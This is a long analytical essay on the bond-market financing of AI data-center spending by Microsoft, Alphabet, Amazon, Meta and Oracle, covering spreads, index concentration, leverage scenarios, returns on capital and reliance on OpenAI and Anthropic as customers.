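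It is harder for both to explain why the price doesn't already include all this. The spending plans are public, and Vontobel described investors asking as early as 2025 why they should buy one huge deal when another was probably close behind. Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga (2026), three Janus Henderson managers who remain cautious about investment-grade technology bonds, give one possible answer in *Après-moi, le déluge*. They note that forecasts of hyperscaler capex had more than doubled since early 2025. Investors who had priced in the earlier forecasts would have priced in less than half of the spending in the later ones.

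Snowden answers that most managers bought too early. In a Barclays survey of American credit managers, only 23% held significantly less hyperscaler debt than their benchmarks. Snowden suspects that the average manager now has losses and little room to buy more, but the survey doesn't establish that. The 23% figure leaves out managers who hold slightly less than their benchmarks, and it could equally mean that more than three-quarters of managers see no good reason to stay away. Some would cite the same reason as J.P. Morgan's private bank, that most of these borrowers have low leverage and rising earnings.

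The critics differ over whether a higher yield would change their minds. In *Why bonds are not the way to play the AI theme* (2026), David Roberts and Alex Ralph, who manage bond funds at Nedgroup Investments, warned investors against looking to a speculative growth story for extra income. They treated the wave of AI debt, which they put at $570 billion worldwide in 2026, as a test of discipline. MacKay Shields, by contrast, said that some bonds were becoming attractive and expected to own more over time. It called the recent rise in spreads warranted but didn't think the adjustment was over.

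Snowden's alternative purchases suggest what terms a cautious lender accepts. One was a bond from Sage, which sells payroll and accounting software to smaller companies. Sage's bonds had fallen in price in February 2026, when new AI tools from Anthropic made investors fear for software companies. The bond matures in February 2031, so Snowden had to judge only whether customers would still rely on the software in four and a half years, whereas a shareholder would have to look ten or fifteen years ahead.

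The other purchase was a bond from the data-center company Equinix, with two working data centers in Slough, west of London, as collateral. The loan equals 55% of their value. If that ratio passes 75%, the bond's terms hold back all the cash the properties produce to protect the lenders. With the loan unchanged, the buildings would have to lose about 27% of their value to reach that point. Amazon's cloud business appears to occupy about 40% of the space, and Microsoft may occupy another 40%. Artemis therefore still depends on the hyperscalers, but as tenants of existing buildings that other companies could rent.

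### Why index funds have to buy anyway

Managers like Snowden can refuse to lend, but a fund that tracks a bond index cannot, because the index weights each borrower by the market value of its debt. Suppose an index contains $1,000 billion of bonds and one company owes $30 billion of that. If the company sells another $20 billion, it will owe $50 billion out of $1,020 billion, and its weight will rise from 3% to 4.9%. A tracking fund with $100 million must then raise its holding from $3 million to $4.9 million. Unless savers have just given it new money, it must sell other companies' bonds to buy these. A company's weight in a bond index therefore rises because it owes more, whereas its weight in a share index rises mostly because investors have come to value it more highly.

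The five hyperscalers' share of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index rose from 2.67% at the end of 2024 to 4.85% by late November 2026, according to figures from the consultancy bfinance that Hedgeweek reported. Because their bonds mature later than average, the five account for 6.3% of the index's sensitivity to interest rates. Vontobel found that the hyperscalers' weight in a global corporate bond index rose from about 1.9% to 2.8% in the first half of 2026.

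Goldman Sachs has called this "concentration without the upside", according to FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026). Share indexes are also concentrated in a few technology companies, but their investors share in the gains if AI succeeds. Active bond managers face some of the same pressure as index funds to buy a large borrower's bonds, because a manager who owns none will lag the benchmark whenever those bonds do well. MacKay Shields says it resists this pressure and that a large benchmark weight is not in itself a reason to own a bond.

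For now, the direct loss to an index fund would be small. If spreads on all five companies' bonds widened by 50 basis points, those bonds would lose about 4.2% of their value, and a fund with 4.85% of its money in them would lose about 0.2%. Many savers also own the same companies' shares, so an AI slump could lower the value of both their shares and their bonds. Altaf Kassam, in the Reuters column that Hedgeweek summarized, warned that shares and bonds have moved together more often since the inflation of 2021 and 2022. An AI slump might break that pattern, however, because investors who sell shares often buy government bonds, and a fall in government yields would offset some or all of the wider spread.

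A downgrade to junk could do more damage. If Oracle fell out of the investment-grade indexes, about $94 billion of its bonds would leave with it, and funds that track the indexes would have to sell at the same time. Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so one more cut by S&P, which would take Oracle to junk, would not remove the bonds by itself. Moody's or Fitch, which both rate Oracle a notch higher than S&P does, would also have to lower it to junk. Some investors' own rules are stricter and could make them sell sooner.

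The growing share of AI-linked companies in the AA index creates a further risk for pension funds. MetLife Investment Management estimates that these companies, including Nvidia, have grown from 0.6% of the index in 2020 to 34.6%. Companies commonly use AA bond yields to calculate what their future pension payments are worth today, and a lower yield makes those obligations larger. If the AI-linked bonds yielded 5.6% and the other AA bonds 5.2%, downgrading all the AI-linked companies to A would lower the average AA yield by about 0.14 of a percentage point. The present value of a pension fund's obligations with a duration of 15 would then rise by about 2%. Any downgraded bonds the fund held would probably have lost value too. Rating agencies are unlikely to downgrade so many companies at once, but downgrading even some of them would affect pension funds that have never bought a hyperscaler's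 bond.

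## The case for continuing to lend

Investors who still buy hyperscalers' bonds generally accept that many more are coming, and think the companies can afford them. Brill, the Invesco manager, made this case on 30 November by comparing the $365 billion that the hyperscalers have added to their debt since the end of 2024 with a $323 billion rise in their yearly EBITDA. Brill's forecast that free cash flow will recover after 2027 depends on EBITDA continuing to grow, by a projected 30% a year until 2029.

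Invesco's portfolios may hold the debt of the companies the column discusses, so the firm could gain if Brill persuaded others to buy. But Brill has also set cash aside for more bonds, and that cash would buy more of them if prices fell.

### Debt against earnings

The companies added about $1.13 of debt for every extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, which is a low ratio. At an interest rate of 5.4% the new debt would cost about $20 billion a year, and the extra EBITDA would cover that sixteen times. For comparison, Oracle can owe 4.5 times its EBITDA before S&P's limit for a cut to junk, while Microsoft's much higher rating comes under threat at about one times EBITDA, as Nangle reported. (S&P counts leases and power contracts as well as debt, so its ratios run higher than Brill's.)

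EBITDA leaves out capex, though, and capex is growing faster than the cash that pays for it. Bank of America's figures show the hyperscalers' capex rising from $240 billion in 2024 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, and their free cash flow falling from $240 billion to minus $180 billion, according to 卜 in *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆*. Adding capex back to free cash flow gives operating cash flow, which would rise from $480 billion to about $1 trillion, an increase of $540 billion a year compared with $960 billion for capex.

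A low ratio of debt to EBITDA means that a company could quickly find the cash to repay its lenders if it stopped building, not that it has the cash already. With $1 trillion coming in each year, the hyperscalers could in principle repay $365 billion in less than five months. But they would probably stop building only if AI had disappointed them, and by then their operating cash flow might be falling too. They would also still owe their off-balance-sheet commitments, which the $365 billion leaves out.

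### If earnings grow half as fast

If EBITDA grew 30% a year for three years, it would reach about 2.2 times its starting level (1.3³). At 15% a year, it would reach only about 1.5 times that level. If debt were the same in both cases, the ratio of debt to EBITDA in 2029 would be 44% higher with the slower growth. Debt would probably differ, though, because companies that earn less than they planned must either build less or borrow more.

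A rough calculation shows how much that choice matters. Assume that the hyperscalers have EBITDA of $800 billion in 2026, a little above the operating cash flow JPMorgan forecast, and debt of $600 billion at the end of the year. Assume also that free cash flow on Brill's path is minus $200 billion in 2027, minus $100 billion in 2028 and zero in 2029, that the companies borrow the whole shortfall, and that their share sales exactly cover dividends and buybacks. If growth is slower, each dollar of lost EBITDA reduces free cash flow by a dollar unless the companies cut capex. This slightly overstates the reduction because their tax bills would fall too, but the calculation also ignores interest on the extra borrowing.

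| Growth in EBITDA and response | EBITDA in 2029 | Debt at end of 2029 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | $1,758 billion | $900 billion | 0.5 |
| 15% a year, capex cut to match | $1,217 billion | $900 billion | 0.7 |
| 15% a year, capex unchanged | $1,217 billion | $1,855 billion | 1.5 |

None of these ratios is alarming. But in the last case the companies would still spend $541 billion more than they took in during 2029, so leverage would keep rising. Slower growth does lenders little harm if the companies cut capex in time, so lenders have good reason to want spending discipline even when today's debts don't worry them.

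The forecast of 30% annual EBITDA growth roughly continues the recent pace. EBITDA was $477 billion at the end of 2024, so if it reaches $800 billion in 2026, it will have grown by about 30% a year. But to sustain that rate, the yearly increase would have to rise from about $160 billion to more than $400 billion by 2029. Amazon's operating cash flow has grown by only about 24% a year since 2024.

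Other forecasters expect a similar recovery. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all six hyperscalers it covers, even Microsoft, and no recovery before 2029. Its models generally assume that revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows in 2028. But these forecasts do little to confirm one another, because they all depend on the same growth in earnings. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* describes that assumption as operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Even at 30% a year, that would take more than four and a half years. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P, likewise considers the biggest risk to the hyperscalers' ratings to be that the expected profits may not arrive, according to 杨 (2026), in *标普全球警告*.

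### Buyers who look at the whole yield

Many buyers judge these bonds by their total yield rather than by the spreads that critics focus on. In Invesco's *Investment grade bonds*, an interview from August, Brill said that most investors care only about the total yield. Corporate bonds look generous by that measure, because investment-grade yields in late November were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, even though spreads were still below 80 basis points. Kevin SigRist, who invests $143 billion for North Carolina's public pension system, told Fortune in March that yields of nearly 5% on hyperscalers' bonds were attractive in themselves.

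Higher yields reduce the amount an insurer must set aside to meet future payments. Suppose it has promised to pay a customer $1,000 in ten years. If it can earn 4% a year, it must set aside $676 today. At 6% it needs only $558, or $118 less. The insurer doesn't have to sell the bonds it buys before they mature, so a wider spread next year would do it little harm unless a downgrade forced it to sell.

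Most of that saving comes from government bond yields, not from lending to companies. If the corporate bond yields 6% and its spread is about 80 basis points, a government bond yields about 5.2%, and the insurer could meet the same promise with $602 of government bonds. Taking the company's credit risk saves only another $44. High total yields therefore explain why insurers and pension funds keep buying, but they don't show that the buyers are well paid for the chance of default.

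Pension funds have a better reason to accept a thin spread. AA corporate yields commonly determine the value of a fund's obligations, so if it held only government bonds, its assets could fall behind those obligations when corporate spreads narrowed. Bonds from Amazon and Alphabet suit pension funds because they are highly rated and can run for thirty years or more. Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets argued in Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* that the companies had chosen Europe partly for its insurers and pension funds.

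Invesco's *Uncommon truths*, with data to 27 November, shows that American investment-grade bonds have tended to return about their starting yield over five-year periods, which now suggests around 6% a year. The bonds' duration explains much of this. If yields rose from 6% to 7% the day after a purchase, an index with a duration of 6.4 would lose 6.4% at once and then earn 7% a year, which averages about 5.7% a year over five years, ignoring compounding. An investor who sells sooner has less time to make up the loss, and in 2026 the total return on global investment-grade bonds has been close to zero. Invesco's strategists bought more American investment-grade bonds in September but still recommend holding slightly less than usual.

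Bank of America's Hartnett goes further and calls technology bonds "diamonds in the rough". Their return relative to the whole investment-grade index has fallen to a 30-year low, and long bonds from Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia mostly yield between 6% and 8%, according to one report. Hartnett also expects governments and central banks to stop yields from rising in a disorderly way, which would protect bond prices. The poor returns mean a new buyer pays less than earlier ones did, but they are weak evidence that prices have stopped falling, since the companies still have so many bonds to sell.

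### Choosing among borrowers

The combined figures for debt and EBITDA obscure large differences between companies, which matter because a lender to Oracle has no claim on Microsoft's cash. S&P expects Oracle's debt, adjusted for other commitments, to reach roughly 4.5 times EBITDA in fiscal 2027, according to PPC Land, which is about S&P's threshold for cutting Oracle's rating to junk. The ratio is down from an earlier forecast of 4.8, partly because Oracle sold $5 billion of convertible preferred shares in February and planned to sell $20 billion of shares.

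Alphabet and Microsoft, by contrast, are far from an S&P downgrade, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported in August. Amazon could lose its AA rating in 2027 unless earnings pick up or capex slows, but Nangle thought a move to high single-A would hardly be a disaster.

Prices have begun to reflect these differences. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) notes that by August the price of default protection on Oracle had multiplied, while prices for the other four companies had risen much less, and from unusually low levels. An average of the five therefore made Microsoft's and Alphabet's bondholders look worse off than they were. Aviva Investors' *Bond Voyage* (2026) also found investors distinguishing more between the companies. Coucke (2026), in *Schroders' Martin Coucke*, sees this "fresh dispersion" in credit markets as an opportunity for active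 managers to look for borrowers whose prices don't accurately reflect the effects of AI.

In the simplest version of this case, a client of Artemis told Snowden that Alphabet and Microsoft were great credits and that their spreads were too wide. Snowden objected that even the sector's best bonds would probably lag the market. That matters a great deal to a fund manager whose clients compare returns with an index, but less to an insurer that plans to collect every coupon until 2036. The glut of new bonds is also less of a problem for Microsoft, which has sold none in 2026, although its existing bonds could still fall in price if investors sold the whole sector.

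Some managers prefer to lend to companies that depend on the hyperscalers. *How to play the AI mega-theme in fixed income* (Kerschner, Lloyd and Koenigsberg, 2026) compared Google's bonds with those of TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers. TeraWulf had leased space on a long contract that Google backed. Its bonds due in 2030 had a junk rating of BB and paid about 260 basis points over government bonds, while Google's paid 35. If creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, the extra 225 basis points would cover a default rate of 3.75% a year.

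Google's backing makes that trade tempting, but the lender must still judge whether the backing would cover everything that could go wrong at TeraWulf. Conditions in the wider market for such debt have also worsened since March. By October, prices of recent bonds from CoreWeave and other neoclouds were falling, Yang reported.

Brill sees another way to lend to the AI boom without buying more hyperscaler debt. In the August interview, he favored banks, which earn fees from the bond sales, and the utilities and industrial companies that supply and build data centers. He noted that technology still makes up only 6% to 8% of corporate bond indexes, compared with 35% to 50% of some share indexes. But a bondholder who spreads money across these industries is less diversified than it may seem, because a halt to data center construction would hurt many of them together. Brill acknowledged that some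 people call it "all one big trade".

Lenders who choose by credit quality also have to keep checking it. *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 19 October S&P's top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings, although the agency suspected the companies had more AI-linked liabilities than it knew of. Eleven days later S&P gave Meta a negative outlook. In Livewire Markets' *Tech companies are piling on debt. Should investors care?*, an investor named Bourke compared the spending to the Manhattan Project and thought even strong companies would tolerate downgrades to stay ahead. According to the same article, trouble should appear in spreads and liquidity before it threatens solvency, and in the longest bonds first. A lender who accepts that view can still buy, but has good reason to choose shorter bonds.

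### Why Brill lends and waits

Brill thinks yields on technology and AI debt could present a "generational opportunity", but he is holding cash back because he expects the bonds to get cheaper. The companies' earnings make him confident that they will repay, but he is cautious about prices because of how much they still need to borrow. By August there had already been seven investment-grade bond sales of $25 billion or more in 2026, as many as in the previous seven years combined.

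Suppose a manager can buy a hyperscaler's bond with a spread of 100 basis points and a duration of 8, or hold a government bond of the same duration for six months and then decide whether to buy. Waiting costs half a year's spread, or 0.5%. If the spread widens by 50 basis points, the manager avoids a 4% loss and comes out 3.5% ahead. If it narrows by 20 basis points, the manager misses a 1.6% gain as well as the 0.5% and ends up 2.1% behind. If those are the only two outcomes, waiting has the higher expected return when the chance of widening is above 37.5%.

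A manager who is unsure of the odds can buy some bonds now and keep the rest of the money for later. This limits regret either way, and it suits someone who has to keep up with an index. Brill has traded this way before. He said in an Invesco interview that his team had reduced risk early in 2026 when spreads were narrow, bought after the conflict with Iran widened them, and cut back once they narrowed again. In August he hoped the usual September rush of bond sales would give him another chance to buy.

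At the end of November he was still holding cash in reserve, and lenders were asking for higher yields and better protection in their contracts. If many managers are also holding cash, that should limit how far spreads widen, because they will start buying once the bonds are cheap enough. Borrowers would then still be able to raise money, but they would pay more for it.

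## The companies' case for spending, and whether returns bear it out

A higher interest rate will deter a company only if it expects its data centers to earn little more than the interest. Executives at the hyperscalers expect them to earn far more. When reporting third-quarter 2026 results, they could point to customers waiting for capacity, huge orders and cloud businesses that were growing faster than before. The companies could also lose older businesses to a rival with better AI.

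### Customers, orders and rivals

Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, brought in $33.2 billion from July to September, 48% more than a year earlier. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company has struggled to open data centers fast enough and to divide the capacity between its partners and its own AI models. If customers are already waiting, a new data center should fill up soon after it opens. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter fell short of its own forecast of more than $50 billion. The shortfall could be due to restraint or to late deliveries of chips or buildings.

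Google Cloud, Alphabet's equivalent of Azure, grew 82% in the second quarter and 103% in the third. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), attributed the second-quarter growth to strong demand for AI.

One large customer's accounts also suggest that capacity is scarce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, Fortune reported from a securities filing of 2 November. Few companies would pay extra for short-term capacity if there were plenty to rent.

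Customers have also signed up for years ahead. Microsoft's commercial customers have ordered $677 billion of services that it has yet to deliver, 73% more than a year before, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. This backlog, formally called the remaining performance obligation, equals more than two and a half years of Microsoft's total cloud revenue at the latest quarter's pace. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) gives Google's backlog as 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, which would be somewhat more than $500 billion.

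Microsoft also sells AI directly to office workers and programmers. Its Copilot assistant had 30 million paid users by the summer, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. Some customers now pay according to use, and Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that their number grew by more than 75% in the third quarter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that under this arrangement customers' spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". (Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves.) Customers who pay by use can stop at any time, so continued payment would be good evidence that the product is worth its price. But the number of these customers may have been small before it grew.

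The fear of falling behind is easiest to see at Alphabet. Growth in Google's search business slowed to 12% in the third quarter, from 19% in the first and 17% in the second, and was below the 15% analysts had expected. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quoted David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, on investors' fear that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise". Alphabet would rather people who replace search with a chatbot used its own. Its Gemini app has a billion users, and Pichai said that AI had helped the number of searches grow at its fastest rate in five years.

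Spending of this kind may protect profits without adding to them, which makes its return very hard to measure. Suppose that without AI, search revenue would have grown by 5% instead of 12%. The difference would be about $4 billion in the quarter, a large return on the spending. But nobody can observe how fast revenue would have grown without AI, so an executive could use the same argument to defend almost any budget.

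### A shareholder's view of the debt, and Hartnett's

Mike Seidenberg, who manages the Allianz Technology Trust, a fund that invests in technology shares, called the hyperscalers' borrowing as much an opportunity for growth as a threat in Investment Week's *Allianz Technology’s Mike Seidenberg on the ‘opportunity and existential threat’* (2026). Seidenberg also argued in July, in Portfolio Adviser's *Allianz's Seidenberg* (2026), that AI could be the next structural cycle in technology. A shareholder who believes this has good reason to welcome debt, because shareholders keep whatever debt-funded projects earn above the interest.

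Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist, warned in September that the hyperscalers, once prized for their unspent cash, now need lenders and must be "kind of subservient to the bond market". If yields or spreads rise too far, Hartnett said, the spending will not happen, Pringle reported. Hartnett saw voters as the other threat, a few weeks before the midterm elections sent AI shares down.

As Queen argued, higher borrowing costs will do little to deter executives who expect returns of 30% or more. Hartnett's warning is therefore most serious if returns fall far below what executives expect, or if lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate.

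### What $100 billion must earn

Return on invested capital is a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money shareholders and lenders have put into the business. An investment creates value for shareholders only if this return is higher than the cost of capital, which is the return shareholders and lenders together could expect elsewhere for the same risk.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers. Of this, $60 billion goes on chips and other equipment that last five years, and $40 billion goes on buildings that last twenty. The cost of capital is 8%. Ignoring tax, the first year must bring in:

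- $12 billion for the wear on the equipment (60 / 5)
- $2 billion for the wear on the buildings (40 / 20)
- $8 billion for the investors (8% of 100)

The company needs $22 billion in the first year, after paying for power, staff and other cash costs. The amount falls each year, to about $17.5 billion in the fifth, because the company has less money tied up in ageing assets. The five-year total is $98.8 billion.

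The answer depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If newer chips make the equipment worthless after three years, its depreciation rises to $20 billion a year, and the data centers must bring in $30 billion in the first year. A company that assumed five years would report $12 billion of depreciation a year, overstating its annual profits by $8 billion until it corrected the estimate.

Suppose the company borrowed $30 billion of the money at 5.5% and shareholders supplied the other $70 billion. Interest is $1.65 billion a year. If the data centers bring in $18 billion instead of $22 billion, operating profit is $4 billion and the return on invested capital is 4%, half of what investors could expect elsewhere. The $18 billion still covers the interest almost eleven times, so it would take a far worse result to stop the interest payments.

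Repaying the loan may be harder than paying the interest. The next table assumes that the whole $30 billion falls due after five years, when the equipment wears out, and that shareholders take no money out before then. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Cash earned each year, before interest | Five years' cash, after interest | Left after repaying the bond | Left after also replacing the equipment |
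|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0, falling to 17.5 | 90.55 | 60.55 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 81.75 | 51.75 | −8.25 |
| 12 | 51.75 | 21.75 | −38.25 |

At $12 billion a year, bondholders get everything they are owed if the company stops buying equipment. Shareholders, who put in $70 billion, are left with $21.75 billion in cash and buildings with a book value of $30 billion, so the spending was a bad investment even though the loan was sound.

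To stay in business, though, the company must replace the equipment, and then even $18 billion a year is not enough. It has to borrow again, and a new lender will ask what the last $100 billion earned. Creditors who expect a borrower to refinance its debt therefore have a direct stake in returns to shareholders, even if those returns barely affect this year's interest payment.

Seidenberg might see an opportunity because debt raises shareholders' return when an investment does well. With the same figures, if the $100 billion returns 15%, it earns $15 billion and lenders take $1.65 billion, which leaves shareholders with 19% on their $70 billion. If it returns only 4%, debt lowers the shareholders' return to 3.4%.

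To prove that AI spending creates shareholder value, a company would have to show that its AI assets earn a return above the cost of capital after full depreciation, with revenue from customers who can afford to keep paying. Revenue growth is evidence of demand but not of such a return, because a company can grow very fast by renting out its chips too cheaply.

### Growth and profit in the cloud

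Google Cloud comes closest to passing that test, because Alphabet publishes the unit's profit as well as its revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's operating income as $11.12 billion, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier. Microsoft includes Azure's profit in its much larger Agents and Infra segment, which had revenue of $76.8 billion.

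| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating income | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | More than $500 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Part of a larger segment | $677 billion for all of Microsoft's commercial services |

Google Cloud's operating income was 36% of its revenue, up from about 24% a year earlier, so Alphabet does not seem to have achieved its growth by cutting prices. At a yearly rate, operating income rose by about $30 billion. If that extra profit came from the $159.8 billion Alphabet spent on capex over the year to September, the return was about 19% before tax.

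That estimate could be much too high or much too low. Much of the year's equipment has probably only just come into use or is still uninstalled, so its full depreciation isn't yet in the accounts. With the same mix of equipment and buildings as in the example, $159.8 billion of assets would add about $22 billion of depreciation a year. Subtracting all of that from the $30 billion would reduce the return to about 5%. But equipment that isn't yet in use hasn't earned anything either, and some of it will serve Google's search engine or its own AI models. The cloud results are good news for creditors, but creditors can't tell from them what the latest $159.8 billion will earn.

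Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, erasing more than $280 billion of market value, while Microsoft's initially rose by more than 4%. Wagner wrote that Google Cloud had performed well but "the problem is everything else". Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, thought investors were reacting to how Alphabet was funding its AI spending, not to a lack of customers. In June the company had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. That suits bondholders better than existing shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

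The return on Meta's spending is harder to judge because the company earns most of its money from advertising. Its revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, and AI that chooses ads well may have contributed a lot to that. But advertisers pay for the ads, so the accounts can't separate out the AI's contribution. S&P considers Meta's ability to make money from AI limited, which was one reason for its negative outlook in October, according to Yicai.

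Moody's has found that, across the industry, spending on computing power and infrastructure far exceeds revenue from AI applications. Revenue should be well below capex while a company is building quickly, because a data center earns money over many years. The $100 billion in the example had to bring in only $22 billion in its first year. The main concern is whether revenue will catch up with spending.

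Liu Yanjun, a managing director at S&P, told Yicai that the development of AI was real but that investment might have run ahead of demand. Customers are queuing for capacity in the data centers that exist in 2026, but much of the present spending is for ones that will open later, and a shortage now is only weak evidence about demand in 2028. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, thinks that competition from open-source AI models, which anyone may run, is slowly eroding AI companies' profits. If so, people could use more AI every year while suppliers earned less from each use.

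### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

A few customers account for much of the growth. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. In the year to June, OpenAI had brought in $24.1 billion, an average of $6 billion a quarter. If its payments a year ago were no higher than that average, they have since risen by at least $4 billion, which is more than a quarter of the roughly $15 billion increase in Microsoft's quarterly revenue.

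OpenAI is even more important to Microsoft's AI business. An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributed around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). If that share applies to the year to June, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34 billion, of which only about $10 billion came from other customers. That is small compared with its planned capex of $175 billion, although the non-AI parts of Azure also need data centers.

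Microsoft's backlog also depends on OpenAI, which committed in October 2025 to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The backlog was then about $391 billion and has since risen by about $286 billion, or 73%. If the whole $250 billion is still in the backlog, orders from everyone else grew by just 9%. If OpenAI has already used $30 billion of its commitment, they grew by about 17%. Either way, the 73% headline figure is a poor measure of growth in orders from ordinary corporate customers.

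Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. If Microsoft's $677 billion backlog already includes that amount and still includes all of OpenAI's $250 billion, the two AI companies account for about 44% of it.

A customer's promise to buy is valuable only if the customer can pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That equals a little over two months of OpenAI's latest spending with Microsoft, and a customer that buys more will normally owe more, so the increase is not alarming in itself. Lenders would have reason to worry if the unpaid bills started to grow much faster than Microsoft's sales to OpenAI.

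Anthropic's finances give a supplier reasons both to trust such a customer and to doubt it. According to Fortune's report on the November filing, the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge.) The revenue is probably the best evidence that the demand is real, because it ultimately comes from people and companies that use AI.

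But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its prospectus listed at least $389.9 billion of commitments for computing power from companies including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceX's AI division, Herrera noted. The filing of 2 November put Anthropic's total future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The larger figure presumably includes obligations that the smaller one leaves out.

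At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. If it had to pay the $895 billion evenly over six and a half years, the length of its Microsoft contract, it would owe about $138 billion a year, or twice its revenue. The actual timetable may be longer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the latest quarter, and two more quarters like that would take it past $138 billion a year. But growth was down from 144% the quarter before, and according to a Fortune headline about the prospectus, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so it has years of fixed costs without guaranteed income to pay them.

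The suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic and supplies it with chips.

These arrangements make revenue a less reliable guide to returns. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on computing power from the same cloud company. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but it has only received its own money back, plus a stake in the developer. It also had to pay for the data center and electricity. The investment makes money only if the developer's customers eventually pay enough. This is less of a concern with Anthropic, whose revenue already covers most of its costs, than with a developer that relies on its investors' money.

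The main danger for bondholders is that several things go wrong together. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft would lose a customer that brings in $40 billion a year at the current pace, its stake in OpenAI would be worth less, and some of its data centers would need new tenants. Microsoft could probably find them while capacity is scarce, but OpenAI would be most likely to run short after a general fall in demand for AI, when other suppliers would be looking for tenants too. Tobias Adrian, a special adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that the investments linking AI companies could quickly spread one company's losses to many others, Yicai reported. S&P is watching for overcapacity and signs of whether demand will last, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

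Microsoft would survive the loss of OpenAI more easily than most of OpenAI's other suppliers. OpenAI supplies 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and Microsoft's operating income was $45.9 billion in the third quarter. If a smaller company lost the same customer, its lenders would have much less income to rely on for repayment.

### The return that companies do not publish

S&P found that none of the six largest spenders gives a figure for its return from AI. The companies may have good reasons. A cloud company that published its profit on each AI contract would help its customers bargain and its rivals set their prices. It would also have to decide how much of a data center to attribute to AI when the same building serves an email program and a chatbot. But these reasons apply only to an exact figure, and a lender could learn a lot from a rough one.

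Microsoft's recent disclosures are useful but incomplete. In October it reported Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, Bishop noted. It also publishes its revenue from OpenAI, but not the profit on it, as Prior (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. If Microsoft keeps 40 cents of each dollar after all its costs, including depreciation, it would earn $16 billion a year from OpenAI at the latest pace. At 10 cents it would earn $4 billion, a very small return on the large amount of capital it has tied up.

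An outsider can calculate a company's overall return on capital from its published accounts, but that figure combines old and new businesses. Microsoft's operating income rose 21% in the year to the third quarter, helped by office software as well as AI. In October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, or 27% of its workforce, although it expects few to accept. Any savings will raise its profit and so its return on capital, even if its AI data centers earn nothing extra.

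Creditors can at least watch what happens to profit as depreciation catches up with spending. In the third quarter, Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion and its capex was $51.4 billion. If it kept spending at that rate for five years, on the same mix of equipment and buildings as in the example, depreciation on the new assets alone would reach about $36 billion a quarter, compared with operating income of $40.6 billion a quarter now. The new data centers will have to bring in far more than today's do just to keep that profit from falling.

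## How much the companies owe beyond their bonds

Many of the data centers that the hyperscalers will use in 2028 don't yet appear in their accounts as depreciation or debt. Developers are still building them, and the companies have promised to pay rent once they are ready. In mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure, which adjusts the reported figures. They had also committed to another $2.8 trillion of spending, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).

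Companies will have to meet these off-balance-sheet commitments from the same cash they use to pay bondholders. The commitments may also make it harder for a company to stop spending if AI disappoints, and lenders rely heavily on its ability to do so.

### How a company can owe money without recording a debt

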